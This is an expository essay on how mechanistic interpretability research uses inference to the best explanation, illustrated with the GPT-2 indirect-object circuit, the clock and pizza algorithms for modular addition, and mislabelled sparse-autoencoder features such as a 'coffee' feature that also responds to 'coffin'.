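# Inference to the best explanation in mechanistic interpretability

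## What an inference to the best explanation is, and how interpretability uses it

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs in terms of the components inside it. Nobody writes the procedure the network follows. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network does its task well, and the procedure stays implicit in those weights. Researchers therefore observe the network on many inputs, intervene on its components, and propose a mechanism that would account for what they saw. They make an inference to the best explanation when they accept the mechanism because it would explain the observations better than the available rivals.

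Interpretability researchers need inference to the best explanation even though they can read every weight, repeat any experiment exactly and change any internal value at will, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that this complete knowledge covers only the arithmetic. The variables that would make the computation understandable are generally not single neurons or weights, so researchers have to posit them, much as physicists posited subatomic particles.

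One example comes from research on GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given a sentence that opens with "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", it ranks "Mary" above "John" as the next word. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) investigated how the model picks "Mary", the indirect object of the sentence.

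### The form of the inference

We can answer some questions about this model by deduction, where true premises guarantee the conclusion. Given the weights and the sentence, we can calculate every number inside the network and the probability of each next word. We can answer other questions by generalising from a sample. GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences of this kind, so it will very probably do so on the next one. But the claim that some components detect the repeated name while others copy the remaining one describes a process that appears in neither the list of weights nor the count of successes.

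Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, makes the same point with starlight. An astronomer who finds that one star's light is shifted towards red may extrapolate and expect a red shift in the next star's light. But extrapolation can't lead from the shift to the conclusion that the first star is moving away. The astronomer infers that motion because it would explain the shift.

New information can undo a conclusion reached by inference to the best explanation without showing that any premise is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of two men who ended their friendship after an argument and are later seen jogging together. The best explanation is that they have made up, until we learn that they are former business partners with financial matters to settle.

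Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who coined the word "abduction", put the step into a schema:

1. A surprising fact, C, turns up.
2. If A were true, C would be "a matter of course".
3. So there is reason to suspect A.

The schema's conclusion is modest because Peirce meant abduction to propose hypotheses. He relied on deduction to work out their consequences and induction to judge them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that the schema cannot be the source of a new idea, since the hypothesis, A, already appears in its second line. Frankfurt also rejected reading the schema as a filter for choosing which existing hypotheses deserve a test, because endlessly many could pass.

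Gilbert Harman named inference to the best explanation in a 1965 paper. He observed that several hypotheses will generally explain the same evidence, and that one "must be able to reject all such alternative hypotheses" before being warranted in accepting a hypothesis. His main thesis was that generalising from a sample is a special case of this inference, warranted when "all A's are B's" is the best explanation of why every observed A was a B. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* notes that he wrote only two sentences on how to judge which explanation is better, mentioning simplicity, plausibility, how much a hypothesis explains and how ad hoc it is.

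Cabrera sets out the usual form of the argument in four steps. There is some fact; a hypothesis would, if true, explain it; no competing hypothesis would explain it better; therefore one is justified in believing that hypothesis over its competitors. Lipton adds that the best explanation must also be good enough in its own right, since scientists sometimes accept none of the available explanations. He also limits the comparison to competing explanations, because two compatible explanations of one fact can both be true.

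The "best" explanation could mean the most probable one or the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. Lipton calls these the likeliest and the loveliest. Saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely correct but explains almost nothing. In interpretability, "this component matters for the task" is likely to be true but explains little, while "this component copies names" could more easily be wrong but would explain far more. Lipton argues that inference to the best explanation must use loveliness to judge likeliness, because a theory on which scientists infer whatever they find likeliest would not explain how they judge what is likely. This view requires showing that lovely explanations tend to be true, and whether explanatory virtues such as simplicity and scope indicate truth is still disputed.

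### What a result does to the odds

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, turns a comparison between two hypotheses into arithmetic. For hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and evidence E, its odds form is:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = ( P(H₁) / P(H₂) ) × ( P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂) )

The left side is the odds between the hypotheses after we see the evidence, and the first factor on the right is the odds before. The last factor, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true.

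Suppose a researcher starts with even odds between two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, and runs an experiment whose result has probability 0.9 under both. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so the odds don't change, however striking the result is. If a different experiment gives a result with probability 0.9 under H₁ and 0.1 under H₂, the ratio is nine, and even odds become nine to one in favor of H₁. If the researcher had started at nine to one against H₁, the same result would have made the odds even. Nine-to-one odds mean a 90% probability for H₁ only if H₁ and H₂ are the only possibilities. If a third hypothesis also gave the result a probability of 0.9, the odds between it and H₁ would not change.

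Bayes' theorem has no term for explanation, and philosophers disagree about how explanation relates to it. In later work Lipton proposed that explanatory considerations should guide the starting probabilities and, where necessary, the likelihoods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that mainstream Bayesians allow any coherent starting probabilities, so it is unclear how this advice applies to someone who already favours the best explanations for no particular reason. A more modest suggestion is that judging explanatory power helps people make rough estimates where they would otherwise be guessing. Interpretability researchers are mostly in that position. Hardly any of them can put a number on how probable an ablation result would be under a rival mechanism, but they can always ask whether the rival would have led to the same result, and that question alone is enough to rule out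 a good deal of apparent evidence.

### The parts of a network

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, of which GPT-2 small has 12. The numbers the network computes while processing a text are its activations. They depend on the input, unlike the weights, which are fixed after training. Each layer of GPT-2 small contains 12 attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's. A head "attends" to a position to the extent that it draws information from there. Each layer also has a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on every position separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total at each position, and the model uses the total at the last position to compute a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. A token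 with a higher logit has a higher probability.

A feature is a property of the input that researchers take the network to represent, often as a direction in its activations. To find features, many researchers train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. The method assumes that features are sparse and linear, and Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add that the activity can also be decomposed in other ways. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers take to produce a given behaviour.

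Ablation means removing or overwriting a part of the model to see what changes. The crudest version sets the part's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts may depend on the part's usual average output. Wang and colleagues instead replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but erases the information about which name occurs twice. Activation patching replaces an activation from one input with the activation from another and measures the effect on the output. Path patching, a variant by Wang and colleagues, replaces activations only along chosen routes, which separates a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads.

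### The indirect object circuit as first claimed

The proposed algorithm has three steps: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues assigned these steps to 26 attention heads in seven classes. Their metric was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, which averaged 3.56 over sentences built from 15 templates.

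Wang and colleagues worked back from the output. Path patching showed that only a few heads in the final layers had a large direct effect. Three of these raised the score of the right name and attended mainly to its position. Wang and colleagues hypothesised that these heads copy whatever they attend to, and called them name mover heads. To test this, they fed the internal state at each name's position through a head's output weights, as if the head were attending to that position alone. The name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the score of the name they attend to.

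Something must make the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Wang and colleagues patched the inputs to the name movers' attention, and the results pointed to four S-inhibition heads (S for subject), whose output makes the name movers attend less to "John". Two signals could have this effect, the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. The researchers built inputs in which the two signals disagreed and found that both matter, but position matters more. The position signal comes from duplicate token heads, which attend from the second "John" back to the first, and from induction heads, which get the same information with the help of previous token heads.

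Wang and colleagues did not expect the seventh class of heads. They ablated all three name movers at once to check whether they had overlooked any heads that do the same job. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying. They called eight of these backup name mover heads. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and they suggested that this may have rewarded a model that tolerates missing parts. Their reasoning closely follows Peirce's schema, in which a supposition would make a surprising fact a matter of course, and so there is reason to suspect that the supposition is true. They did not pursue this explanation further and called for more work.

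They ran three checks on the circuit as a whole. The first was faithfulness, or how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the rest of the model is ablated, which came to 87%. The second was minimality, or whether every head contributes, and each one accounted for at least 1% of the original logit difference in some setting. The third was completeness, or whether the circuit and the full model still behave alike after both lose the same heads. The two behaved alike when the heads were chosen at random or by class, but when a search picked heads to make the two differ, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

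If we write the argument as an inference to the best explanation, the observations are the model's success on the task, the patching effects, the attention patterns and the copying scores. The hypothesis is that the 26 heads carry out the three steps. Wang and colleagues do not list rival hypotheses, but their controls and comparisons imply several.

| Rival | Expected under both | Result that could separate them |
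|---|---|---|
| The model uses grammar: it outputs the name that is not the subject of the last clause | Success on the ordinary test sentences | Mentioning the indirect object a second time raises errors from 0.7% to 23% |
| The name movers favour the right name in these sentences without copying names in general | Patching them lowers the right name's score | Copying scores above 95%, against under 20% for an average head |
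| A smaller circuit, without backup or negative heads, is the whole mechanism | High faithfulness | Random and class ablations expose the smaller circuit; the targeted search exposes both |

The large sample in the grammar row barely helps to choose between the two rules. In every ordinary test sentence the repeated name is also the subject of the last clause, so both rules give the same answer, and the likelihood ratio of all 100,000 successes is close to one. The rules give different answers on the modified sentences, and the errors there are evidence against a purely grammatical rule. The extra length did not cause those errors, because when Wang and colleagues added a control sentence that repeated the subject instead, errors fell slightly, to 0.4%. The modified sentences are also evidence against the three-step algorithm as a full account. With both names repeated, the algorithm has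 no name left to output, yet the model still ranked the right name higher about three times in four. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand what happens in these sentences.

Faithfulness is even less useful for choosing between circuits. The smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference and the larger, published circuit within 0.46, so on faithfulness alone one would pick the smaller. The case for the larger circuit rests on the completeness check, but the circuit passed only the easier versions. Other researchers have since put it through harder tests.

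### How researchers describe the work

Wang and colleagues write of hypotheses and experiments to verify them, as is normal in the field. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) lists activation patching and path patching among the tools for validating interpretability hypotheses. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) divides the work into finding the part of the network responsible for a behaviour and then giving each piece an explanation that people can understand. Both descriptions leave room for Peirce's proposing step and for a test, but neither has an explicit step for choosing one explanation over another. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) reports that some philosophers distinguish weak abduction, which only generates a hypothesis, from strong abduction, which infers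 the best one.

This is not unique to interpretability. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* warns philosophers against assuming that a scientist who reads a result as support for a hypothesis has ruled out the alternatives, or even thought of any. When a critic raises a rival explanation, the experimental design may already exclude it, or the scientist may concede the point and run another control. A series of experiments may together justify a claim that no single one of them could. "Abductive" therefore describes the argument that a mechanistic claim needs more accurately than it describes how the researchers were reasoning at the time. Hu and colleagues come close to asking for the missing comparison with rival explanations. They observe that a single intervention effect can fit different accounts of what a component does, and they want researchers to state the operation they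 have in mind and derive predictions that would distinguish it from its competitors.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi approach the matter from the other end and ask what a mechanistic explanation must be before anyone compares it with another. They set four conditions:

- **Model-level.** It concerns the network itself, and leaves aside the surrounding software that samples text, calls tools or manages prompts.
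- **Ontic.** It refers to things that really exist. "The aether pushed the bottle and the bottle pushed the pen" gives a chain of causes and fails here.
- **Causal-mechanistic.** It runs step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "Metals expand when heated" cites a law; an account of atoms vibrating harder and moving apart gives the mechanism.
- **Falsifiable.** Some possible result would show it to be wrong.

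The indirect object circuit is about the model, it names real components, and the modified sentences show that it can fail a test, but it has gaps. Wang and colleagues intervened on attention heads and left the MLPs in place, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed. They also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want more than matching outputs. They call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer match the network's activations. The 87% figure measures only the final output. A false explanation can also meet all four conditions, and a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), covers how to rank the valid candidates.

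A competing description treats interpretability as statistical estimation. On this view, a method takes a sample of inputs and returns a circuit or a feature as an estimate. As with any estimate, one should ask how much it would change with another sample, and whether the data and assumptions single out one answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) borrows the term identifiability for the second property, and counts an explanation as identifiable when exactly one algorithm meets the agreed standards of validity. A sceptic who thinks in terms of explanation will look for a rival explanation that fits the same results, while one who thinks in terms of estimation will rerun the method on fresh inputs or on a network with random weights.

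## Where candidate explanations come from, and which rivals never get considered

Interpretability researchers who use inference to the best explanation can choose only among hypotheses that somebody has proposed. If the true mechanism isn't among them, even a careful comparison will lead to a wrong explanation. So how researchers generate hypotheses matters as much as how they compare them.

### Two routes to a hypothesis

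A mechanistic explanation has to give an algorithm and locate it in the network, and researchers can start with either task. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* calls these two strategies "what-then-where" and "where-then-what".

On the where-then-what route, researchers first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts do. Wang and colleagues did this with GPT-2 small. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the same approach on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, to learn how the model picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. They succeeded in finding the last stage of the circuit. Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, but just 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the total positive direct effect on the right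 letter, and patching all 45 at once recovered almost all of the model's performance.

Interpreting the heads was harder than locating them. Some of the heads attend to the correct letter and copy it, and the researchers hypothesised that these heads find the letter by its place in the list, as "the Nth item in an enumeration". This explanation worked to some extent on ordinary questions, but it explained only part of what the heads did when the researchers replaced the labels A to D with random letters.

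On the what-then-where route, researchers write down an algorithm with named intermediate variables, then search the network's activations for a place that could represent each variable. To test a match, they change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether both outputs change in the same way. A computer can search for the matching places, but it can't yet choose the algorithms. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* notes that no systematic method exists for deciding which algorithms to test, and that earlier researchers had proposed a few by hand.

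Researchers also inspect weights directly. When they find a regular pattern, trying to explain it can lead them to an algorithm they had not considered.

To explain a single neuron or feature, researchers usually start with a list of the inputs that activate it most. A person reads the list and writes down what the inputs have in common. Sparse autoencoders produce far too many features for people to label this way, so researchers now have language models write the labels. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes the standard procedure. A language model reads texts on which the feature is active and proposes a label, then uses the label to predict how active the feature will be on other texts. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. The procedure scores one label at a time and doesn't require a rival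 label to be proposed.

Each of these methods can yield an account of how a network *could* do something without showing that the network does it that way. Philosophers of science distinguish these as how-possibly and how-actually explanations. Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, describes how-possibly models as loosely constrained conjectures about a mechanism that would produce the behaviour, while a how-actually model describes the real components and what they do. The difference is obvious on the what-then-where route, because researchers specify the algorithm before they look inside the network. It is easier to overlook on the where-then-what route, because the heads in a circuit are real, but the job a researcher assigns them may only be one they could do.

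### The best of a bad lot

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen turned the problem of the missing hypothesis into an argument against inference to the best explanation in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). It goes as follows:

1. Inference to the best explanation selects the best of the hypotheses that people have actually come up with.
2. To judge one hypothesis better than the others is to make a comparison, and the comparison gives no reason to think that the truth is among them.
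3. If the truth is not among them, the best of them is false.
4. So nobody should believe the best hypothesis without some further reason to think that the truth is on the list.

Van Fraassen grants, for the sake of argument, that scientists rank hypotheses well. His point is that they may be ranking a bad lot.

He anticipated the reply that evolution has made humans good at thinking of true hypotheses. He answered that natural selection favors traits that aid survival, which does not require true theories about things nobody can observe. The reply looks even weaker for neural networks, because our ancestors never had to form hypotheses about them.

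Another reply is that adding "none of the above" to the list guarantees that it includes the truth. But "none of the above" does not imply how probable a given ablation result would be, so the other hypotheses can hardly be compared with it.

Lipton made a more ambitious reply in 1993. Scientists use background theories to rank hypotheses, so their rankings can be reliable only if those theories are mostly true. But they accepted those theories through earlier inferences to the best explanation. If van Fraassen grants that the ranking is reliable, he must also grant that scientists have often had the true hypothesis among their candidates, and it would be odd if they no longer did. This argument has some force for a mature science but less for interpretability. Researchers know the network's arithmetic for certain, but they did not learn it by inference to the best explanation, and they have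 only a short record of successful inferences about algorithms.

One can also concede the argument and claim less, namely that the evidence supports the best hypothesis over its listed rivals. Bayes' theorem shows what this concession costs. Suppose, as before, that hypotheses A and B start at even odds and that a result has probability 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B, which leaves A at 0.9 if there are no other possibilities. Now suppose that a hypothesis C, which nobody considered, deserved half of the starting probability, with a quarter each for A and B, and that C also gives the result a probability of 0.9. Then:

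P(A | E) = (0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.225 / 0.7 ≈ 0.32

The probability is about 0.64 for C and 0.04 for B. The odds of A against B are nine to one in both calculations, so a researcher who considered only those two compared them correctly but was wrong to treat 0.9 as the probability that A is true.

Even if C has only a tenth of the starting probability, including it lowers A's final probability from 0.9 to 0.75. A would also end at 0.75, instead of 0.32, if C had half of the starting probability but the result had a probability of only 0.1 under C. Researchers can therefore partly protect themselves against hypotheses they haven't thought of by choosing experiments whose predicted result would be surprising on almost any other account.

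### Alternatives that nobody had conceived

Van Fraassen's argument shows that the truth might be missing from the list of candidate explanations. P. Kyle Stanford, in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), argues from the history of science that it regularly has been. Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if they have thought of all the serious ones. Stanford finds that they repeatedly failed to think of a very different theory that their evidence supported just as well, and that later scientists did conceive of. He infers that scientists today are probably in the same position with their most fundamental theories.

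Stanford's main cases come from nineteenth-century work on heredity. Charles Darwin supposed that every part of a parent's body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and build the corresponding parts of the child. On this view, the parent's features help to cause the child's. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously conceived of the idea that one inherited material produces the features of both parent and child, so he did not weigh and reject it.

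Michael Devitt replies that scientific methods have improved, so the failures of earlier scientists are a poor guide to how well present ones will do. Stanford answers that modern science may be worse at exploring radical alternatives, because peer review and competition for grants favour cautious projects. Anjan Chakravartty replies that parts of old theories often survive in their successors, so a realist can believe those parts whatever new theory comes along. This reply requires a way to tell in advance which parts will survive.

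Stanford accepts elimination where there is good reason to think that the list of candidates is complete, as when a mechanic works through the few things that can stop an engine. Researchers can get close to this for very small networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* used networks with a handful of neurons, for which a computer could list every candidate of a given type. Several candidates then passed all the tests, but that is a separate problem from an incomplete list. For larger networks, researchers have written down only a few of the enormous number of possible algorithms. How much this matters in practice is partly an empirical question, and researchers have now studied one toy task enough to give a partial answer.

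### The clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a much smaller network of the same type as GPT-2, to add numbers modulo 113. Modular addition wraps around as hours do, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. They trained the network on 30% of all pairs of numbers. It memorised these first and only much later began to get the other pairs right, a delay that researchers call grokking.

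The discovery followed Peirce's schema fairly closely. According to the paper's own statement of who did what, Tom Lieberum found a "surprising periodicity" inside the network, and Neel Nanda then worked out from the weights an algorithm that would make it a matter of course. Others later named this algorithm the clock:

1. Turn each number into an angle. The network represents *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, and does the same for *b*.
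2. Add the angles with the standard identities, such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. Give every possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is right.

With a single value of *k*, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. The network therefore adds the scores for several values of *k*, whose waves all peak together only at the right answer. Nanda and colleagues found that their main network used five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

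A weighted sum of the five score formulas accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits sharply increased the network's error, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. These results are very strong evidence that the network adds with a few waves. But much of this evidence would also fit any other algorithm built on the same waves, and in early 2023 nobody had proposed another.

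### The pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues supplied one later that year in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and behaved like a clock. In the other, they fixed the attention to weight every position equally. This network also placed the numbers on circles and got every answer right, but it differed from a clock in two ways. Its logits responded the same way to a small change in either input, and the logit of the right answer depended on the difference between the two inputs.

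To account for this, Zhong and colleagues proposed that the network works inside the circle. It takes the midpoint between the points for *a* and *b*, which a little trigonometry puts at

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × ( cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2) )

The second factor depends only on the sum. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza. To find the sum, the network only has to determine which slice contains the midpoint. It can do this without multiplying its inputs, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, and the simple units in an MLP can easily compute absolute values. The score for an answer *c* is |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference.

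The algorithm has a weak spot where that factor is zero. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. The network gets around this by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one need not be opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues therefore measured two quantities on which the two algorithms should differ. Gradient symmetricity is the average similarity between a logit's responses to small changes in each of the two inputs, and it equals 1 when the responses are identical. Distance irrelevance is close to 0 if the right answer's logit depends only on the difference between the inputs, and closer to 1 if the difference hardly matters.

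| Measurement | Ordinary attention (clock) | Fixed attention (pizza) | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.33 | 0.99 | The clock multiplies the inputs; the pizza averages them |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 | Only the pizza's score contains the difference |
| Accuracy with three circles kept | 100% | 91.4% | The pizza is unreliable for opposite numbers |

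Zhong and colleagues also fitted both score formulas to the fixed-attention network, one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits, and the clock formula explained 75%. Without the pizza formula for comparison, a researcher could easily have taken 75% as a decent fit and concluded that the network used a slightly imperfect version of the clock algorithm.

Even the enlarged list was short, because the main results of Zhong and colleagues cover only networks that arrange the numbers in nearly perfect circles. These made up 34% of their one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest also learned to add well, but they used lines, three-dimensional curves and other arrangements, and the researchers left those algorithms for later study.

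### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the contrast between clock and pizza was a matter of detail. They started from the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that a number modulo 91 is determined by its remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13. If these are 3 and 10, the number can only be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of equally spaced numbers, called a coset, and the two sets have one member in common.

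Their first hypothesis was that networks use this theorem whenever the modulus has suitable factors. Early results agreed with it, since the networks preferred frequencies that divide the modulus. But a network often learned only one such frequency, along with others that do not divide the modulus, and the researchers found no meaningful difference between the neurons for the two kinds of frequency. They therefore loosened the hypothesis to say that each neuron responds to an "approximate coset", a set of numbers that are close together when one counts around the circle in steps of the right size, and that the network finds the answer where many such sets overlap. They proved that a network can clearly separate right from wrong answers using a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained used about that many.

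A network can implement this abstract algorithm with either a clock or a pizza, so all three descriptions could be correct. McCracken and colleagues compare the algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, made a stronger claim that does conflict with the earlier account: the clock is "theoretically plausible" but "does not occur naturally in practice". In Craver's terms, that makes the clock a how-possibly explanation. The team downloaded one of the clock networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined all the neurons of one frequency together. If attention had already added the angles, the inputs to these neurons should have formed a circle, but they formed a filled disc, as in the pizza network. Hundreds of newly trained networks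 with ordinary and fixed attention were also very similar to each other. Only networks that receive the two numbers side by side, without attention, kept both angles separate, in the shape of a torus (the surface of a doughnut). According to the paper, no one had identified this possibility before.

That conclusion holds for the clock as Zhong and colleagues defined it, with the angles already added by the end of attention. It less clearly holds for the account by Nanda and colleagues, in which attention and the MLP do the addition between them, because a disc halfway through does not contradict that account. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report that some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks already contain a wave in the sum. Gradient symmetricity still separates those networks from the fixed-attention ones on average, though not in every case. Part of the dispute is about how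 different two computations must be to count as different algorithms.

Researchers still test the clock only against the pizza. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) asked whether networks trained by different learning rules learn the same algorithm for addition modulo 31. A good fit could not settle this, because the clock's formulas explain 81% of the variance in artificial pizza data and the pizza's formulas explain 81% in artificial clock data. So they measured how much adding the pizza formulas to the clock formulas improved the fit. The gain was 0.19 for artificial pizza data and never more than 0.0012 in their trained networks. Distance irrelevance was above 0.97 throughout.

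This rules out the pizza convincingly. But their networks receive the two numbers side by side, the design in which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the torus. Both statistics use only the logits, so they can't show what the first layer represents. Under most of the learning rules, the clock formulas left between a third and well over half of the logit variance unexplained. Sager and colleagues checked whether the unexplained part was similar across training runs of their standard network, which would have suggested a second shared computation, but found little sign of similarity.

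Researchers can also miss a hypothesis because their measuring tool doesn't reveal the evidence for it. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) examined networks that had learned modular multiplication. It applied the same Fourier transform that had revealed a few clean frequencies for addition, and found that these networks used all frequencies about equally. Multiplication therefore seemed to need a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the choice of transform. Modulo a prime, every nonzero number is a power of one suitable base, and multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. A transform that arranges the numbers by exponent again shows a few clean frequencies,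 and the network turns out to be running the clock algorithm on the exponents.

Carrying a hypothesis over from a toy model to a large language model can also mislead. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, adds months and weekdays with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary decimal addition. That mechanism consists of circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, whereas someone who knew the work on modular addition might expect a circle of 12 for months and a circle of 7 for weekdays.

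### Labels for features

A feature label is a much smaller hypothesis than an algorithm, and its rivals are usually easy to state once someone has thought of them. But the inputs people use to write the label may fit those rivals equally well.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They found the sentences that most activated a given neuron in one collection of text, then did the same for that neuron in a different collection. The sentences from each collection often shared an obvious theme, but the theme differed between collections. A researcher with only one of the collections would have confidently labelled the neuron and been wrong about what it encodes.

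Bolukbasi and colleagues gave two reasons for the illusion. First, any collection of text covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. Second, BERT represents similar sentences by nearby points, so the sentences furthest out in some direction are likely to resemble each other even if the direction doesn't stand for a single concept. The top sentences for a neuron are therefore nearly as likely to share a theme if the neuron doesn't encode that theme as if it does. They recommend testing each label on several data sets.

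Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, find that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to overlook that one feature may respond to several unrelated things. Suppose a feature responds only to coffee and a language model labels it "drinks". A random sentence about tax law will not expose the error, because the label correctly predicts that the feature will be inactive. A sentence about tea will, because the label wrongly predicts activity. Ma and colleagues therefore search for sentences that resemble the activating ones but leave the feature inactive. They report that these sentences falsify labels more effectively and expose biases in existing methods. They also replace the single phrase with a label made of several components, which a language model refines step by step.

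Near misses of this kind reveal labels that are too broad. To show that a label is too narrow, we need a sentence that the label excludes but the feature responds to. Ronge and colleagues found several labels that were too narrow when they tried to replicate Anthropic's results on sparse autoencoders with Llama 3.1 and publicly available autoencoders. The basic results held up. For example, a feature in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. When they amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

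A feature in layer 29 had nearly the same label, "references to coffee", but it also responded to the word "coffin". Ronge and colleagues confirmed this by suppressing the feature and giving the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The normal model wrote about a coffin, while the altered model wrote "casket" instead. Testing the feature on sentences about drinks would have missed this, and so would searching for near misses by meaning, because "coffin" resembles "coffee" only in spelling. A feature labelled "Morocco" also responded to other words containing "mor", and one labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences responded to a photographer's exposure settings.

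Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so these cases show that such errors exist but not how common they are. It also isn't always clear what went wrong. For "exposure", they suggest that the feature may combine several human concepts, that the language model may have described it badly, or that steering with it may have failed.

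## What makes one explanation better than another

Sometimes a measurement can decide between competing explanations, as when Zhong and colleagues compared the clock and pizza algorithms. More often, the candidates fit the existing results about equally well, or the best-fitting one is also the most complicated. Researchers then appeal to explanatory virtues such as simplicity and scope.

In *Evaluating Explanations* (May 2025), Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi collected explanatory virtues from four philosophical traditions, wrote formulas for most of them and used the virtues to grade interpretability methods. They call a property of an explanation a virtue only if it reliably indicates truth, and they use "explanatory value" for any property that researchers prize, whether or not it indicates truth.

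### The virtues and their formulas

Let E be an explanation and x the data it was built to explain, made up of observations x₁, x₂ and so on. Three of the virtues come from the Bayesian tradition and depend on how probable E makes the data:

- Accuracy = P(x | E)
- Descriptiveness = log P(x₁ | E) + log P(x₂ | E) + …
- Co-explanation = log [ P(x | E) / ( P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) × … ) ]

Descriptiveness measures how well an explanation E predicts each observation taken alone. Co-explanation measures how much E gains by predicting that the observations go together. Their sum is the logarithm of accuracy, which is the likelihood in Bayes' theorem.

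Suppose two attention heads are each active on half of all inputs, and explanation E is that a single earlier component switches both of them on. For any one input, E assigns a probability of 0.5 to each head being active. It also assigns 0.5 to both being active, because under E neither is ever active alone. If both are active, the co-explanation is log₂(0.5 / 0.25), or one bit. An explanation that treated the heads as independent would assign the same observation a probability of 0.25, so one bit of co-explanation corresponds to a likelihood ratio of two in favour of the common switch. Ten independent inputs on which the heads are either both active or both inactive would raise the ratio to 1,024.

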